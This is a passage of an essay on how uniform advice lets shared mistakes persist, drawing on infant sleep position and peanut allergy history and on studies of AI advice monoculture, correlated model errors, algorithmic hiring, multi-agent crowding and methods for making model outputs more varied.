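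In *Läkarråd ökade risken för plötslig spädbarnsdöd* ("Doctors' advice raised the risk of sudden infant death"), the Swedish doctors Högberg and Bergström (1997) say they think the idea of putting babies to sleep on their fronts came partly from the treatment of unconscious soldiers in the Second World War and the Korean War. Medics laid these soldiers partly face down so that they would not choke. Research on premature babies also seemed to support front sleeping, and a congress of paediatricians in Vienna in 1971 helped to spread the advice in Europe. Older people still remembered the previous custom. When Bergström left his son asleep on his front in a pram outside a shop in 1965, an elderly woman rushed in to raise the alarm.

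Researchers had comparison groups throughout this period. In the studies that Gilbert and colleagues collected, 4% of healthy babies slept on their fronts in Northern Ireland in 1965–67, and 72% did in parts of the United States in 1978–79. By 1970, researchers in London and Northern Ireland had each published a study comparing babies who had died with babies who had not. In the two studies combined, the odds of dying were nearly three times as high for babies on their fronts as for babies on their backs (odds ratio 2.93, plausible range 1.15 to 7.47).

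But nobody combined them, and researchers published nothing more on the effect of sleeping position until 1986, although several teams had collected data. In a large American study, 85% of the babies who had died were found on their fronts. The researcher dismissed this, saying the rate was similar among other babies in the community, but reported no figures for them.

The popularity of the advice also made the harm look smaller. The odds ratio was 2.95 in studies published up to 1995, mostly of parents who had not been warned against front sleeping, and 6.91 in later studies. Gilbert and colleagues attribute much of this difference to a "healthy adopter" effect. Families at low risk were more likely to follow whatever doctors recommended, so front sleeping looked safer while it was the norm and more dangerous once doctors advised against it. Bereaved parents may also have been reluctant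 to report a position they had since learned was harmful.

### Hong Kong and the Netherlands

Comparison with places and periods that had other habits helped to expose the mistake. In *Sudden infant death syndrome in Hong Kong*, Lee, Chan and colleagues (1989) counted 21 cot deaths among 70,519 births in a year. That rate, 0.3 per 1,000, was far lower than in many Western countries. Parents in Hong Kong traditionally laid babies on their backs to avoid suffocation.

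That comparison was not conclusive on its own, because Hong Kong differed in other ways. None of the mothers interviewed smoked, and most babies slept in the same area as their parents. Lee and colleagues thought the noise and movement of crowded homes might also protect babies. Differences in diagnosis mattered too, since an earlier count had found only 0.04 deaths per 1,000. A comparison within Hong Kong was more useful. There, 7 of 16 babies who had died usually slept on their fronts, compared with 2 of 32 living babies. These numbers are small, but they were consistent with the European studies.

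Dutch parents did not traditionally lay babies on their fronts, but they took up the practice in the 1970s. Cot deaths rose from 0.44 per 1,000 births in 1969 to between 1.08 and 1.31 in 1977–87 (Engelberts, Kostense and de Jonge, 1991, *An analysis of trends in the incidence of sudden infant death*). In October 1987 a paediatrician gave a widely publicised lecture on the danger. Högberg and Bergström report that 46% to 56% of Dutch babies slept on their fronts before the lecture and 19% did a year later. Cot deaths fell from 1.04 per 1,000 in 1986 to 0.44 in 1991, the same rate as in 1969, before the practice spread (Engelberts, Burgmeijer and colleagues, 1993, *Sleeping position for infants and cot death in The Netherlands 1985-91*). Dutch doctors performed autopsies on only 50% to 60% of infants who died, so some of the rise and fall could reflect changes in which deaths they classified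 as cot deaths.

A similar fall in the English county of Avon was easier to interpret, because researchers could compare it with a prediction. Between 1987–89 and 1990–91, the share of healthy babies there who slept on their fronts fell from 58% to 28%. *Can the fall in Avon's sudden infant death rate be explained by changes in sleeping position?* (1992) calculated that this should have reduced deaths from 3.5 to 2.0 per 1,000, and the actual figure was 1.7. By 1991 researchers in nine countries and territories had linked front sleeping with cot death, according to The Lullaby Trust's *Sleeping Position* (2026). National campaigns followed, and cot deaths fell by 50% to 70% in many countries.

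Gilbert and colleagues estimate that a systematic review of the evidence from 1970 onwards might have prevented more than 10,000 deaths in Britain and at least 50,000 in Europe, the United States and Australasia. These figures are rough because the researchers assume that the death rate would otherwise have stayed at the level reached just after the British campaign.

Variation therefore made the mistake possible to find, but didn't ensure that anyone would find it soon. The comparison groups existed for at least sixteen years before most researchers used them. Newspapers did little to speed this up. *Informal knowledge transfer in the period before formal health education programmes* counted 249 articles on cot death in *The Times* and *The Guardian* from 1985 to 1991, of which 20 mentioned sleeping position. Nobody ran a trial. Theory did more harm than good. In 1944 a New York pathologist,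 Harold Abramson, noticed that two-thirds of babies who apparently suffocated were lying face down, and health officials briefly warned parents. A year later a paediatrician, Paul Woolley, covered babies' faces with blankets and a rubber sheet, found that the oxygen in the air they breathed fell only under the rubber sheet, and rejected suffocation as the explanation.

AI might have shortened this delay, since a model that could search the medical literature in 1970 could have put the two studies together in minutes. But a chatbot trained on the parenting books of the 1970s would probably have repeated what many of them recommended, and given families in Hong Kong the same advice.

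### Avoiding peanuts

Variation led researchers to suspect that the standard advice on preventing peanut allergy was wrong, and a trial confirmed it. In 1998 the British government advised families with a history of allergies not to give children peanuts before the age of three, and the American Academy of Pediatrics issued similar advice in 2000. The reasoning was that children could not become allergic to a food they had not been exposed to. Peanut allergy still became more common.

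Israeli parents, meanwhile, often gave their babies a puffed peanut snack. George Du Toit, Gideon Lack and colleagues compared the two countries in *Early consumption of peanuts in infancy is associated with a low prevalence of peanut allergy* (2008). They surveyed the families of 5,171 schoolchildren in Britain and 5,615 in Israel, all of them Jewish, to reduce genetic differences between the groups. Peanut allergy affected 1.85% of the British children and 0.17% of the Israeli children. In a separate survey of babies aged 8 to 14 months, the typical Israeli baby ate 7.1 grams of peanut protein a month and the typical British baby ate none.

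The tenfold difference could have had other causes, because British and Israeli children also differ in climate, diet and medical care. The same group therefore ran a trial called LEAP, published in 2015. It recruited 640 babies aged 4 to 11 months who had severe eczema, an egg allergy or both, and assigned them at random to eat peanut regularly or to avoid it until they were five. By then, 17.2% of those who had avoided peanut were allergic to it, compared with 3.2% of those who had eaten it. Among babies who already showed a mild reaction to peanut in a skin test, 35.3% of those who avoided it became allergic, compared with 10.6% of those who ate it.

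American and British authorities had already withdrawn the advice to avoid peanuts in 2008 and 2009, for lack of evidence. After the trial, doctors began to recommend feeding peanuts early to babies at high risk. The advice to avoid peanuts had come from theory, but theory also gave reasons to doubt it. Researchers had shown that animals fed a protein early could learn to tolerate it, and Lack had suggested that babies become allergic through contact with the skin. Without the example of Israel, someone might have tested these ideas eventually, but there would have been much less reason to pay for a five-year trial.

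### Finding a mistake after everyone has converged

Even when everyone follows the same practice, researchers can find a mistake by running a trial, working out what the practice should do, or waiting for the advice to change.

A trial creates a comparison group, but it may have to be very large when the outcome is rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 3 and 1 deaths per 1,000, researchers would need about 7,800 babies in each group. For LEAP, 640 babies in total were enough because peanut allergy was common among those it recruited. According to *Obstructive sleep apnea is position dependent in young infants*, a study would need more than 7,600 babies to compare a treatment's safety with that of front sleeping, and more than 76,000 to compare it with that of side sleeping, which is much less risky.

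Trials may also become unethical once one practice is standard. Researchers who wanted to know whether back sleeping worsens breathing pauses in newborns could not assign babies to sleep on their fronts. In *Sleep position and sleep apnea in newborns*, they instead studied babies in intensive care, some of whom slept in other positions for medical reasons, such as an operation on the spine. Such exceptions preserve a little variation. But sick babies may respond differently from healthy ones, and the advice on front sleeping began when people applied lessons from sick patients to healthy babies.

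People can spot a mistake without a comparison group when they understand the cause well. They know that ten times the right dose of paracetamol would harm a baby, for example, and a chatbot that recommended it would contradict every textbook. However, Spock and Woolley also thought they understood why babies choke or suffocate, and their plausible explanations led to the wrong recommendation. An explanation that nobody has tested against results is therefore weak protection against a shared mistake.

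**A change of advice** lets researchers compare people before and after it, as in the Netherlands. AI companies make this possible each time they replace a model. If researchers recorded what each version recommended, they could check whether injuries or hospital visits changed soon after each release. This works best when the change is sudden and the result follows quickly. Most cot deaths occur in the first six months of life, so a change in the death rate was visible within a year or two. But someone saving for retirement might use a dozen versions of a chatbot, and no one could say which version's advice had caused the result. The comparison would also fail if the new version had the same fault as the old one. A company could instead deliberately randomize its advice.

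Comparisons over time can also reveal side effects of good advice. In Finland, doctors diagnosed more babies with flattened heads as back sleeping spread, according to *Prevalence and Temporal Trends of Deformational Plagiocephaly and Brachycephaly in Finland*. The change was gradual, so it is harder than in the Netherlands to rule out other causes, such as doctors looking more carefully.

### Which mistakes would last longest?

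How long a shared mistake lasts depends largely on how soon people see its results and how easily they can trace those results back to it.

| Decision | When the result appears | What one family can tell | What could expose bad advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to bake bread | Within hours | Whether it worked | One person's experience |
| How to settle a baby at night | Within days or weeks | Little, because babies' sleep changes anyway | A comparison of many families |
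| Which position a baby sleeps in | Within months | Almost nothing, because deaths are rare | Records of tens of thousands of babies |
| When to give a baby peanuts | Within years | That the child is allergic, but not why | A comparison of countries, followed by a trial |
| How to save for old age | Within decades | Whether the money lasts, but not how much was luck | Economic theory, or records kept for decades |

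AI companies learn mainly about mistakes that show up quickly, as in baking bread, because users usually rate answers or complain before they can see results that take months or years. A model could therefore become more reliable at everyday tasks while a mistake about saving or diet went uncorrected. This is a reason to worry more about shared advice on decisions with slow results, but it is not evidence that current chatbots give bad advice on them.

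### Can contradictions reveal a shared mistake?

Comparing chatbots' answers is much faster than waiting for results, but agreement can hide an error that they share. Gorbett and colleagues call it a *false agreement* when two models both accept the same false claim. If the first model accepts a fraction *p*₁ of false claims and the second a fraction *p*₂, the earlier formula for two advisers becomes:

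rate of false agreement = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

If two models each accept 10% of false claims and their error correlation, *ρ*, is 0.4, both will accept the same false claim 4.6% of the time (0.01 + 0.4 × 0.09 = 0.046). A user who assumed their errors were independent might expect 1%. Comparing the models' answers would expose 54% of each model's errors, instead of the 90% it would expose if the errors were independent.

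Normally, researchers need to know which claims are false to calculate this. Gorbett and colleagues found a way to prove that some shared errors exist without knowing the answers. They pair each claim with its opposite, so that exactly one of the two is true, and ask each model about both separately. In one pair, the first claim was that 61 is smaller than 72, and the second was that 61 is larger. A model that accepts both claims has accepted a false one, so two models that each accept both share an error.

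Suppose two models answer questions about 100 such pairs, and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In six of those 10 pairs, both models also accept the true claim, so their contradictions prove that they share at least six errors. In the other four, at least one model rejects the true claim and so doesn't contradict itself, which means the test can't prove a shared error.

The method can miss errors that both models share, and further analysis of the same answers cannot fix this. If both models accept a claim and reject its opposite, their answers form the same pattern whether they are right or wrong. Logic can therefore establish a minimum number of shared errors, but it cannot rule out more.

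In tests of 15 open models, contradictions revealed 71% to 98% of shared errors, depending on the question set. Much of this was due to the models' tendency to answer yes to everything, and correcting for it lowered the range to 30–78%. On three of the sets, typically 8% to 37% of what two models both accepted was false, but contradictions could prove only 2% to 11% of it false. A more consistent model would contradict itself less often, so this method would reveal fewer of its mistakes even if it made just as many.

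Low confidence can also help reveal shared mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues used the models' internal activity to estimate how sure each model was of the claims that both accepted. They then ranked these claims by the confidence of whichever model was less sure. About 23% of the lowest-ranked tenth were false, compared with 10% of all the claims both models accepted. A person checking advice could start with these low-confidence claims, but would still miss errors that both models were confident about.

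These tests used short statements, and much advice doesn't have a clear opposite. Advice to put babies to sleep on their fronts does, since a chatbot could judge both "babies are safer on their fronts than on their backs" and the reverse. But the experts who gave that advice would have accepted the first claim and rejected the second, so they were wrong without contradicting themselves.

### When do people stop checking?

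All these methods depend on someone checking, and people may check less when they see that others don't. In *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, Biswas (2026) simulated 400 people who repeatedly faced a task. Each time, they could solve it alone, accept an AI's answer unchecked, or check the answer, which took time and effort. They learned how far to trust the AI from their own results and, in some versions, from other people's. Checking showed them how good the answer was, while accepting it unchecked left them with a vaguer and more favorable impression.

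Connecting people to one another made their levels of trust in the AI more alike but hardly changed the average, and didn't by itself make them rely on the AI too much. Checking collapsed only when seeing others accept answers unchecked made doing the same more attractive. In simulations with a poor AI and hard tasks, people checked 29% of the time without this social effect and 0.2% of the time when it was strongest. At that strength, seeing every neighbour accept answers unchecked added as much to the appeal of doing so as 0.6 of a correct answer. Losses from unchecked bad answers rose from 0.30 to 0.52 per task, on a scale where 1 would mean everyone accepted a completely wrong answer every time.

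Biswas also analysed a simpler version with an equation. If *u* is the share of people who accept answers unchecked, it settles where:

*u* = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*θ*(*su* − *c*)))

Here *s* is the strength of the social effect, *c* is the ordinary advantage of being careful, and *θ* (theta) measures how reliably people choose the more attractive option. If *θ* is 10, *s* is 0.6 and *c* is 0.3, the equation has two stable solutions, in which about 7% or about 93% of people accept answers unchecked. The same people with the same AI could reach either state, depending on where they started, and a small change could move them from one to the other. Two stable solutions are possible only when *θ* times *s* is greater than 4 and *c* is within a certain range.

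In the full simulation, where people differed and kept learning, checking declined smoothly as the social effect grew stronger, with no sudden tipping point. Biswas points out that a gradual decline would be harder to notice in real life.

When people could see others checking, they copied them, and the collapse reversed. In one simulation everyone ended up checking, but the pull towards checking was more than three times as strong as the pull away from it. Weaker versions brought only a partial recovery. Reducing the effort of checking to a quarter raised the checking rate only from 4% to 12%, because people still saw others accepting answers unchecked.

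The model isn't based on measurements of how strongly people influence one another, so it can't predict whether real users will stop checking. It also overstates what checking achieves, because it assumes people can always find out how good an answer was. A parent in the 1970s who checked one book's advice to put babies to sleep on their fronts could easily have found another book that agreed.

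## When is it better for everyone to get the same advice?

Whether uniform advice helps or harms depends on the kind of decision. When campaigns advised all parents to lay babies to sleep on their backs rather than their fronts, cot deaths fell by at least half in many countries. Further research comparing the two positions would not have justified having half of all parents keep the old practice.

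| Kind of decision | Example | What uniform advice does |
|---|---|---|
| One answer is right for everyone, and people know it | Laying a healthy baby on its back to sleep | Helps, because any variation is error |
| The right answer depends on circumstances | When to put a child to bed | Helps people in typical circumstances and misleads others |
| Nobody knows the right answer yet, and people must find it by trial | At what age to give a child a smartphone | Brings the best current guess to everyone, but makes a better answer harder to find |
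| A choice loses value as more people make it | Which road to take to work | Causes crowding |

Whether people saving for old age should all get the same advice depends on the question. Nearly everyone does well to spread their savings over many companies. How much each person should save depends on their income and debts. Nobody knows how best to prepare for a retirement that may last forty years. If an adviser recommends the same small company to millions of savers, their buying drives up its price and each gets less for their money.

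People can also misjudge which kind of decision they face. In the 1970s, many doctors thought the best sleeping position for babies was settled.

### The case for uniform advice

Much variation is error. If two doctors treat the same illness differently and one treatment works better, the other doctor's patients get worse care. Harmful customs can also last for generations, because people copy their parents whether or not a practice works.

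When people copy those who are more successful, bad practices disappear only gradually. In the earlier example of four communities, 3% of people still had the worst practice after two rounds of copying. If each round takes a generation, those people would be using a practice worse than one their grandparents' neighbours already had. The shared adviser in that example immediately raised the worst-off community's score from 2 to 6. As with AI advice on saving, the people with the worst practices have the most to gain.

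*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) adds two arguments for ranking job applicants with one shared algorithm. Discrimination may be easier to find and remove when every decision comes from one ranking than when many rankings interact. One algorithm can also pool many judgements. In the paper's simulations of 1,000 candidates, firms hired the best people when they all used the average of their separate estimates. Firms that each used their own estimate did almost as well, and firms that all relied on the same single estimate did worst. But an algorithm can pool separate judgements only if somebody keeps producing them.

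The main reply is that uniform advice helps immediately but does harm later, as in the simulations where heavy AI users did better at first but fell behind over generations. Hedden and Raghavan also show how this can happen when people have to find the right answer by trial. Suppose everyone has seen a few early results for each of two practices and chooses the one with the better record so far. If the better practice had an unlucky start, people stop trying it, so its record never recovers.

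A population with one shared record can get stuck in this way after a single run of bad luck. If the population is divided into groups that see only their own results, every group has to have the same bad luck. If each group has a 20% chance of abandoning the better practice, three independent groups would all abandon it only 0.8% of the time, compared with 20% for a single group that includes everyone. The advantage is smaller in Hedden and Raghavan's model because all the groups start from the same early results. Still, they prove that over a long enough period, people with one shared record fail to identify the better practice more often than people with separate records.

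Keeping groups separate has a drawback, since some of them use the worse practice until somebody compares the records. The shared record also fails less often if a few people keep testing the neglected option because they take risks, want something different or ignore the recommendation. Companies such as Google and Netflix show users some results that the companies themselves rate lower, to learn from the response.

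Whether everyone should get the same advice therefore depends on how good the current advice is. If it prevents deaths, as the advice to put babies to sleep on their backs does, delaying it for the sake of future discoveries would be indefensible. If it is hardly better than what people already do, as may be true of advice about smartphones, there is little immediate benefit to offset the later loss of discoveries. That loss is also easy to overlook, because people don't know which better practices they failed to discover.

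### How can a more accurate algorithm make everyone worse off?

Uniform advice can also do immediate harm. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) studied *monoculture*, where many decision makers rely on the same method and so tend to make the same choices and mistakes. They proved that firms can all hire worse people with a shared algorithm than with their own recruiters, even if the algorithm is more accurate than any of the recruiters.

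This example uses their set-up with invented numbers. Two firms each want to hire one of three candidates. Ana is worth 10 to either firm, Ben is worth 5 and Cora is worth 0, but the firms don't know these values. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own recruiter or an algorithm available to both. One firm, picked at random, hires the top candidate on its list. The other then hires the highest-ranked remaining candidate on its own list.

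The algorithm ranks all three correctly 50% of the time, swaps Ana and Ben 25% of the time, and swaps Ben and Cora 25% of the time. Each recruiter is less accurate, ranking all three correctly 40% of the time and making each of the two swaps 30% of the time.

1. **If both firms use the algorithm**, they have the same list and hire its top two names. Cora gets a job whenever the algorithm ranks her second, which is 25% of the time.
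2. **If both use their own recruiters**, Cora gets a job only when the first firm takes Ana (70%) and the second firm's recruiter ranks Cora above Ben (30%). That happens 21% of the time. If the first firm takes Ben by mistake, the second firm gets Ana, whatever its recruiter thinks of Cora.
3. **Each firm still prefers the algorithm**, whichever method the other uses:

| Firm's own method | Other firm uses its recruiter | Other firm uses the algorithm |
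|---|---|---|
| Recruiter | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Algorithm | 7.19 | 6.88 |

*Average value of the person the firm hires.*

Both firms therefore adopt the algorithm, and each ends up with 6.88, down from 6.98. Neither can gain by going back to its recruiter while the other keeps the algorithm.

The loss in this example is only about 1.4%. Kleinberg and Raghavan give another example with a loss of about 4%, and one with three firms in which the average value of a hire falls from 0.552 to 0.551. Sharing the algorithm causes a loss only if it is just slightly better than the recruiters. If it ranked Cora second less than 21% of the time, both firms would gain by sharing it. The result also depends on the pattern of mistakes. Under one standard model of ranking errors, sharing has no effect beyond that of the algorithm's accuracy, and under some others a firm does better using the same ranking as its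 competitor.

### What happens with many firms?

The loss can be larger in bigger markets. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which half of all applicants are highly productive and two firms each hire a quarter of the applicants. If one firm's AI reads CVs and the other's reads letters, 73% of the people hired are highly productive. If both read the same type of document, the figure falls to 69%, even though CVs and letters are equally informative.

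When very many firms judge applicants independently, they can together pick out almost exactly the best ones, even if each firm judges poorly. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) explains that an applicant needs only one high score to get an offer, and stronger applicants are much more likely to get such a score from at least one firm. If the firms share an algorithm, each applicant gets a single score, so a strong applicant whom it underrates has no second chance at a high one.

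Peng and Garg's later paper, *Wisdom and Foolishness of Noisy Matching Markets* (2024), shows that independent judgements work this well only if extreme errors are rare. If extreme errors are common, the highest score usually reflects somebody's wild overestimate, and the market ends up choosing people at random. A shared algorithm with any accuracy at all would then do better.

Applicants may also prefer the shared algorithm. In Peng and Garg's 2023 model, everyone the algorithm favours gets offers from every firm and takes their first choice. *Correlation of Rankings in Matching Markets* (2025) found that outcomes for applicants became more efficient overall as rankings of applicants became more alike, but inequality could rise if the rankings agreed more about one group than about another.

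Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) show in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that the harm is limited. If each firm chooses the source of advice that serves it best, the total value of the people hired is at least half of the best possible total, though losing half would still be serious. This result assumes that no candidate has negative value and that each source is more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than incorrectly.

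Simulations with real résumés suggest that accuracy can matter more than independence. When Kim and colleagues matched applicants to firms that each had one job, firms did worst if they all used the same randomly chosen model. They did best if they used the latest models from different companies, although those models shared more errors than randomly chosen models did.

In Baek, Bastani and Chen (2025), *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture*, firms that share a score waste interviews by all pursuing the same top candidates. Nearly all of this loss can disappear if the firms account for one another's choices. But they can't easily learn from their own records how many rivals are interviewing each candidate, so the platform has to give them that number.

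*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examined 4 million real applications to 156 employers that used one vendor's algorithms to score applicants on online games. Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4% were recommended for rejection from all ten, more than would be expected by chance. Applicants would have to apply for 25 positions to bring this risk below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the recommendations were independent. Hedden and Raghavan object that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people will go without a job under any system, though a shared algorithm changes who they are.

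The hiring results don't apply directly to practices such as bedtimes, because many families can use the same bedtime at once. But competition has the advantage of making firms try different candidates, while nothing similar makes families try a second-best bedtime. Firms that agree on the best candidate can't all hire her, so most of them have to hire someone else, and they learn how that person performs.

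### When too many people make the same choice

Traffic shows the harm from crowding more directly. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had 50 AI agents, all running on the same small OpenAI model, choose repeatedly between two identical roads. The travel time in minutes was:

travel time = 20 + 80 × share of agents on that road

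Splitting the 50 agents evenly between the two roads would give everyone a 60-minute trip. When a message before each round named the road that had been less crowded in the previous one, agents averaged 64 minutes. With an added warning that many drivers were likely to see the message and switch, about 96% of the agents used the same road, and the average rose to 95 minutes. With 47 agents on one road and three on the other, an agent on the crowded road could have cut its time from 95 minutes to 26 by switching alone. Few switched, and the jam was still there after 100 rounds. In their written reasons, the agents mostly mentioned other drivers switching.

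Groups of 20 people who got the same warning averaged only 62 minutes, probably because some habitually took the recommended road and others habitually avoided it. In mixed groups of 15 agents and five people, the people learned to use the road the agents avoided and averaged 44 minutes, while the agents averaged 80.

The size of the effect depended on the model. The warning added only about 3 minutes with a Claude model and 5 with a Gemini model. The original model did better when it reasoned before choosing. But a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6 Luna, crowded one road at its default settings even without the warning.

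Correct information can cause crowding too. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, showed agents that a failed server was working again. That server could complete six of the nine remaining jobs, and another could complete two. In one set of 24 trials, agents running on a Claude model all chose the recovered server every time, so six jobs succeeded instead of a possible eight. With two other models, agents spread out and completed more jobs when each was given a different number, without any instruction on how to use it.

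AI models seem worse than people at deliberately making different choices. Ballestero and colleagues asked both to answer open questions, such as naming a city. When rewarded for matching, two copies of the same model agreed 72% of the time and two people agreed 31% of the time. When rewarded for differing, the copies still agreed 27% of the time, compared with 4% for people. Markets may reduce some of this similarity. In the simulated freight market of *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), AI agents made similar choices at first, but whether this lasted depended on how prices, capacities and ratings responded.

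A single AI can also prevent crowding if it manages everyone's requests together. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent acting for a whole group with teams in which each person had their own agent, using 77 simulated scenarios where people shared resources such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. With Claude Opus 5, the single agent achieved 64% of the best possible value from the computing budget, while separate agents that could message one another achieved 30%. At the clinic, the single agent found urgent patients an appointment in time, and rebooked the patients they displaced, in 84% of cases, compared with 71% for separate agents. Clearer instructions raised the separate agents' success rate to 95%.

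The traffic experiment is consistent with this, because the single agent gave different people different advice. It received all the requests and could put one person's job ahead of another's. The separate agents ran on the same model but were less able to do this. A chatbot that advises a million drivers separately is more like those agents, because it advises each driver without access to its conversations with the others.

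All these experiments involved quick choices with immediate results. When results come slowly, crowding could take years to appear. If millions of students trained for the same recommended career, for example, many of them could not easily switch by the time the crowding appeared.

### What does AI advice replace?

People were getting uniform advice long before chatbots, so it is often fairer to compare AI models with another source that many people relied on than with many advisers who disagreed.

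| Source | How many there are | Reach | Speed of revision | Openness to challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National guidelines | Often one per country on a subject | Most families, through doctors and clinics | Years | Critics can quote the text and dispute its reasons |
| Schoolbooks | One or several per subject, depending on the country | Most pupils of a given age | Years | Teachers and parents can read them and object |
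| Bestselling manuals | Many, with a few dominant titles | Up to tens of millions of readers | With each edition | Reviewers and rival authors can criticise them |
| Search engines | One with about nine in ten searches | Most internet users | Continuous | Users can compare sites by different authors |
| AI models | A few companies with most users | More than a billion people | Weeks or months | Users can question an answer, but others don't see it |

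If a chatbot repeats the national guideline on infant sleep, it hardly changes the variety of advice within that country. It may persuade some parents who ignore the guideline to follow it. Variety falls more if the chatbot replaces relatives' opinions, or if it gives the same answer in countries whose guidelines differ. National advice usually applies in only one country, which is why researchers could compare British children who avoided peanuts with Israeli children who ate them.

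AI models also give advice on far more decisions than governments do. Governments mostly issue guidelines on matters that experts have studied, and they don't tell people how to settle a quarrel with a sister or when to leave a job. Chatbots answer these questions too, although the right answer may depend on circumstances or be unknown. AI advice could therefore make people's choices more uniform in parts of life that earlier concentrated sources of advice didn't cover.

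Being able to revise advice faster is an advantage when the advice is wrong. The British government took eleven years to withdraw its advice on avoiding peanuts, while an AI company could correct a similar mistake within weeks. Parents with an old manual may keep following it, but a chatbot's users get the new version automatically. However, a company can introduce a new mistake just as quickly, and without the public consultation that often precedes a change in guidelines.

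Chatbots are easier to question than books but harder to criticise in public. A reader of Spock's manual couldn't ask him why babies should sleep on their fronts, whereas a chatbot's user can ask for reasons and evidence. But Spock's critics could all read the same page, and researchers could still find it decades later. Chatbot conversations are private, and the answers vary with the wording of the question and the version of the model. A parent who persuades a chatbot that its advice is wrong usually changes only that conversation, so the next parent may get the original advice.

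## Can variation be kept or restored on purpose?

A family that tries a bedtime other than the recommended one bears all the risk, but any family can learn from the result. Most people will therefore follow the best advice they can get, even if everyone would eventually gain if some people didn't. Hedden and Raghavan point out that nobody wants to buy a car that is probably worse just to inform later buyers.

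In *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026) calculate how far this problem can push people towards conformity. In their model, writers choose what share *λ* (lambda) of a shared AI's style to adopt. Adopting it makes their texts easier to read, which has a weight of *b*. It also costs them some of their own voice, with a weight of *c*, and makes them stand out less from other writers, with a weight of *θ*. If all writers have the same weights, their styles differ in unrelated ways and *b* is more than twice *θ*, then:

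share each writer chooses = (*b* − *θ*) ÷ (*b* − *θ* + *c*)

share that would be best for all = (*b* − 2*θ*) ÷ (*b* − 2*θ* + *c*)

The value of standing out counts twice in the second formula because a writer who keeps a distinctive style also makes everyone else more distinctive. If *b* is 3 and the other two weights are 1, writers adopt 67% of the AI's style, although 50% would be best for the group. At 50%, the variance between their styles would be 2.25 times as large.

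These weights are invented, and the model is about writing. The gap between private and common interest could be larger for family practices, because when one family tries something different, millions of people could learn from the result. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) discusses a similar problem with knowledge. People who work out an answer themselves also add to what others can learn, whereas an AI's answer helps only the person who asked. In the paper's model, shared knowledge collapses only if people cut their own effort sharply once they have AI. Curiosity or professional standards could keep them making that effort.

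Someone still has to accept the downsides of trying alternatives. Some people do so willingly because they enjoy risk or distrust AI, but they may not choose the practices most worth testing. Governments could pay volunteers, as some medical trials do. AI companies also have a reason to pay volunteers, since a company that finds a better practice can recommend it to all its later users. A company with more users keeps more of that benefit, which is an advantage of concentration. However, its rivals could copy the discovery, and the benefit might come decades after the company pays for the trials.

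### Can companies or users make answers more varied?

The simplest way to vary a model's answers is to raise its *temperature* setting, which makes it choose less likely words more often. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) cites evidence that this adds more incoherence than novelty.

Training can produce differences in meaning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a request and learns to favour those with the highest quality scores, which can lead it to repeat one good answer. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, changed the score with a method called DARLING:

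reward = quality × share of the other answers that differ in meaning

Suppose a model writes four jokes about programming, and two of them use the same pun on "bug". Each of those two differs from only two of the other three jokes, so its reward is two-thirds of its quality score. The other two jokes get their full scores. An unusual but bad joke still gets a low reward, because the reward can't exceed the quality score.

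| Llama model | Before this training | After ordinary reinforcement learning | After DARLING |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller (8 billion parameters) | 5.28 | 2.08 | 5.49 |
| Larger (70 billion parameters) | 2.95 | 2.31 | 4.26 |

*Average number of answers with different meanings on a test of variety.*

DARLING also improved quality, according to AI judges. On one test, the smaller model beat a reference model in 55% of comparisons after DARLING, compared with 49% after ordinary training. When Li and colleagues asked the larger model four times to name one shop that sells leather wallets, the original version chose Amazon every time, while the version trained with DARLING chose Bellroy twice and Fossil and Coach once each.

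Users can also get more variety by changing their requests. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (Deng, Brucks and Toubia, 2026) compared people with GPT-4o at inventing fitness products. Each person or AI session produced ten ideas, which a model sorted by area of fitness, the need they met and type of product. In one condition, each session played a different ordinary person, such as a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding. Each session also first listed its ideas as short titles, then revised them to be bolder and more distinct.

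Each group had 83 people or sessions. People produced 196 different combinations of area, need and type. GPT-4o produced 85 by itself, 152 with the revision step, and 240 with both the revision step and the characters. The characters made sessions start from different ideas but also kept each session closer to its theme, an effect the revision step partly corrected. The revision step didn't help people, who produced 184 combinations with it.

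A newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, needed more help to produce varied ideas. In samples of ten sessions without special instructions, its first ideas covered an average of 4.2 categories, compared with 8.7 for GPT-4o and 14.3 for people. Deng and colleagues suggest that training for reliability may be narrowing the range of models' first ideas.

In *IDEAFix*, Carichon, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tried 25 prompts on five models, with tasks such as designing an irrigation system. Asking for wild or unconventional ideas made individual ideas more novel, but the models' solutions remained similar to one another and mostly involved digital technology.

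The two results are compatible. Deng and colleagues gave every session a different character, while Carichon and colleagues gave all the models the same instructions, which may have moved them in the same direction. Carichon and colleagues also measured similarity partly from wording, which Deng and colleagues found exaggerates how alike AI ideas are. Variation across a population therefore seems to depend more on differences between people's requests than on each request asking for originality. But a parent who wants a bedtime plan has no reason to ask for it as a retired politician, so a company would have to add such differences itself.

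It would also have to check whether the advice stayed good. Deng and colleagues counted different ideas but didn't test whether they were useful. Training a model to imitate the variety of human advice, as described earlier, made its advice worse.

### Why is random variety not enough?

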